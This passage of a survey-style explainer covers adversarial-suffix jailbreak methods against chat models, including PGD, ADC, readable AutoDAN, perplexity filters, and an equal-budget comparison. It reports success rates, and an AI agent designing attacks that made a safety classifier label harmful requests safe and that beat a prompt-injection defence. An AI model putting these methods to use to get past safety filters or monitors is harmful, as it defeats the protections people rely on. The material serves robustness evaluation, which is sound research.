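The early continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA, almost never broke chat models, but later ones do much better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from blends of tokens and adjusts the weights in each blend to push it towards a single token. After each update, it converts the blends into real text, measures the loss of that text and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far.

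Geisler and colleagues ran PGD and GCG with the usual target. PGD did better on Llama 3 8B (57% against 35%), worse on Llama 2 7B (17% against 32%), and about the same on Vicuna. But PGD had 25 tokens on each side of the request, while GCG had 20 after it, so these results don't isolate the effect of the search method.

ADC, another 2024 method, optimizes several suffixes in parallel. Each position in a suffix can start as a mixture of many tokens, and ADC reduces the number of tokens in the mixture as the model predicts more of the target correctly.

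### Readable attacks

A simple defence against gibberish suffixes is to reject text with high perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, tried to get past such filters by writing the adversarial text from left to right, as a language model would. (This is not the evolutionary attack of the same name that Meade and colleagues tested.) Each new token v gets the score

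score(v) = w log p(target | text so far, v) + log p(v | text so far)

where w sets the importance of the attack relative to readability. As in GCG, a gradient produces a shortlist and an exact calculation ranks it. The balance between the two goals shifts by itself. Many words can follow "by", which gives the attack plenty of choice, but after "by inject" almost the only readable continuation is "ing".

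The researchers report that the resulting prompts had lower perplexity than typical user prompts. Prompts from a single source model also transferred better to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's did.

The same lead author later tested this method in *AdvPrefix*. It worked on Llama 3 5.2% of the time with the usual target and 77.9% with the chosen openings, so readability was evidently not what had limited its success.

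A broader test points the same way. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. They set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. It blocked nearly all normal GCG suffixes, so they altered GCG to consider only swaps that would pass, and adapted four other attacks in similar ways. All ten models in the test received Llama 2's safety message. These are the average success rates on 300 HarmBench requests:

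| Attack | Unrestricted (%) | Must pass the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a handwritten template | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN (the evolutionary version) | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 |

GCG's success rate fell by only four points when its prompts had to pass the filter, and GCG still beat the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that success rates on modern safety-tuned models are lower than earlier papers suggested. This is clearly right for GCG, which exceeded 50% only on Starling and Vicuna with the filter on. But random search with a template remained above 60% on every model except Gemma-7B.

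A suffix can pass this filter without being readable, because the filter checks only whether neighbouring tokens often occur together. A stricter setting, which accepted 95% of ordinary text, limited random search to a success rate of about 25% on Llama 2 7B, but it would also reject more legitimate requests. Even the lenient setting blocked 29% of requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish.

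### Thirty-three methods on the same budget

Most of the papers above compare a new method with GCG at its default settings. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 methods under the same limit of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per attack. Each method had to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with no request in the prompt. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the test measures only how well each method optimises.

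By the paper's formula, the compute budget allows roughly 290,000 forward passes of 25 tokens each on a 7-billion-parameter model, or somewhat fewer with the chat template included. An original GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, so GCG had about its usual amount of search.

The table gives average losses over five models for some of the methods and also lists Llama-2-7B separately. The tuned versions use settings that Optuna, an automatic tuning program, found in 100 trials on Qwen2.5-7B.

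| Method | Five-model average | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' variant (best version) | 3.23 | 3.41 |
| *TAO-Attack* (swap selection only) | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 3.42 |
| Merged swaps, from I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.56 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Li and colleagues' variant, tuned | 2.51 | 3.16 |
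| Best two methods designed by AI agents | 1.85 | 4.17 and 4.49 |

In the full results, seven entries beat GCG at its default settings and 25 did worse, although PGD and ADC were behind by less than 0.05. Five of the 25 are older than GCG, so about 20 later methods failed to improve on it.

The best published method, by Li and colleagues, changes how the gradient passes back through the model's layers. The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each token, and the best variant's 3.23 to about 4%. Both probabilities are far too low to produce ten tokens in a row reliably.

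Tuning alone brought GCG to 3.26, level with *TAO-Attack* and almost level with the best variant. A paper that compares its own tuned method with GCG's default settings may therefore be measuring little more than the effect of tuning. Li and colleagues' method also improved when tuned, to 2.51, and stayed ahead of GCG, so tuning doesn't explain the whole difference. Tuning made *TAO-Attack* and ADC worse on average, one slightly and the other considerably, so settings chosen through 100 trials on one model may not be better for others.

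Methods designed by AI agents did better still. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the existing methods and had it design, run and revise new ones without supervision. The best two reached an average loss of 1.85. Most of the progress came from recombining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and the strongest designs combined ADC with the gradient change from Li and colleagues. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library of existing methods.

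The agents' advantage did not extend to Llama-2-7B, where their two best methods did no better than plain GCG and tuned GCG had the lowest loss of all. The agent had worked on Llama 2 for part of the run, so the model was not new to it.

### What the equal-budget test leaves out

To make the methods comparable, the researchers removed the parts designed specifically for jailbreaks, such as judges, refusal penalties and handwritten templates. *Claudini* warns that a method that ranks poorly in this test may still be a strong attack.

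The REINFORCE version of GCG doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 in Geisler and colleagues' test, but its average loss here was about 16, among the worst. Its reward here was based on how many target tokens the model got right, rather than on a harmfulness judge's score. With random targets, that reward must nearly always have been close to zero, leaving the search with nothing to guide it. Random search had an 89% success rate with a template in Boreiko and colleagues' test, but its average loss here, without the template, was 12.33.

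Better target responses produced some of the largest gains on real requests, but they can't help when the target is fixed and random. The comparison therefore shows which methods optimise well but not which attacks succeed most often.

The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded in two tests. In one, the attacks had to make OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for safety, classify harmful requests as safe. Methods the agents developed on this model succeeded on up to 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The other test was prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. Agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 trials, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline, although the agents had developed them on other models with random targets.

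In both tests, the goal was to make the model produce the target itself, which was a "safe" verdict in one and a particular word in the other. A lower loss should therefore lead to success much more reliably in these tests than in an ordinary jailbreak, where the target is only the opening of an answer.

### What a low GCG score can mean

A low success rate for GCG may reflect a search that was too weak, too poorly tuned or aimed at the wrong target. Llama 3 8B is the clearest case. Four studies tested it with both plain GCG and a stronger attack:

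| Study | Plain GCG (%) | Stronger attack (%) | What the stronger attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues | 9 | 95 | Random search with a template |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16 | 70 | Target responses chosen for the model |
| Xiao | 20.5 | 96.0 | Choice of swaps |
| Geisler and colleagues | 35 | 73 | Judge's score as the objective |

The studies differ in their requests, judges and prompts, so only the two rates within a row are comparable. Still, the difference between those rates is in the same direction in all four studies. Someone who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model was robust.

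The same mistake can make a defence look better than it is. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by the circuit breakers defence. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with its usual objective and 23% with the new one. Their abstract reports 50% for the new objective, but that figure covers only requests on which an attack had already worked against the undefended model, with the harmful replies from those attacks as a starting point.

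Ranking models by how well they resist GCG can also give the wrong order. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues without the filter, GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest rate for any model, and on 14% of requests to Gemma-7B. Random search with a template succeeded on 95% of requests to Llama and 46% of requests to Gemma. Gemma was the hardest of the ten models to break with the strongest attack because it often produced the target and then refused anyway.
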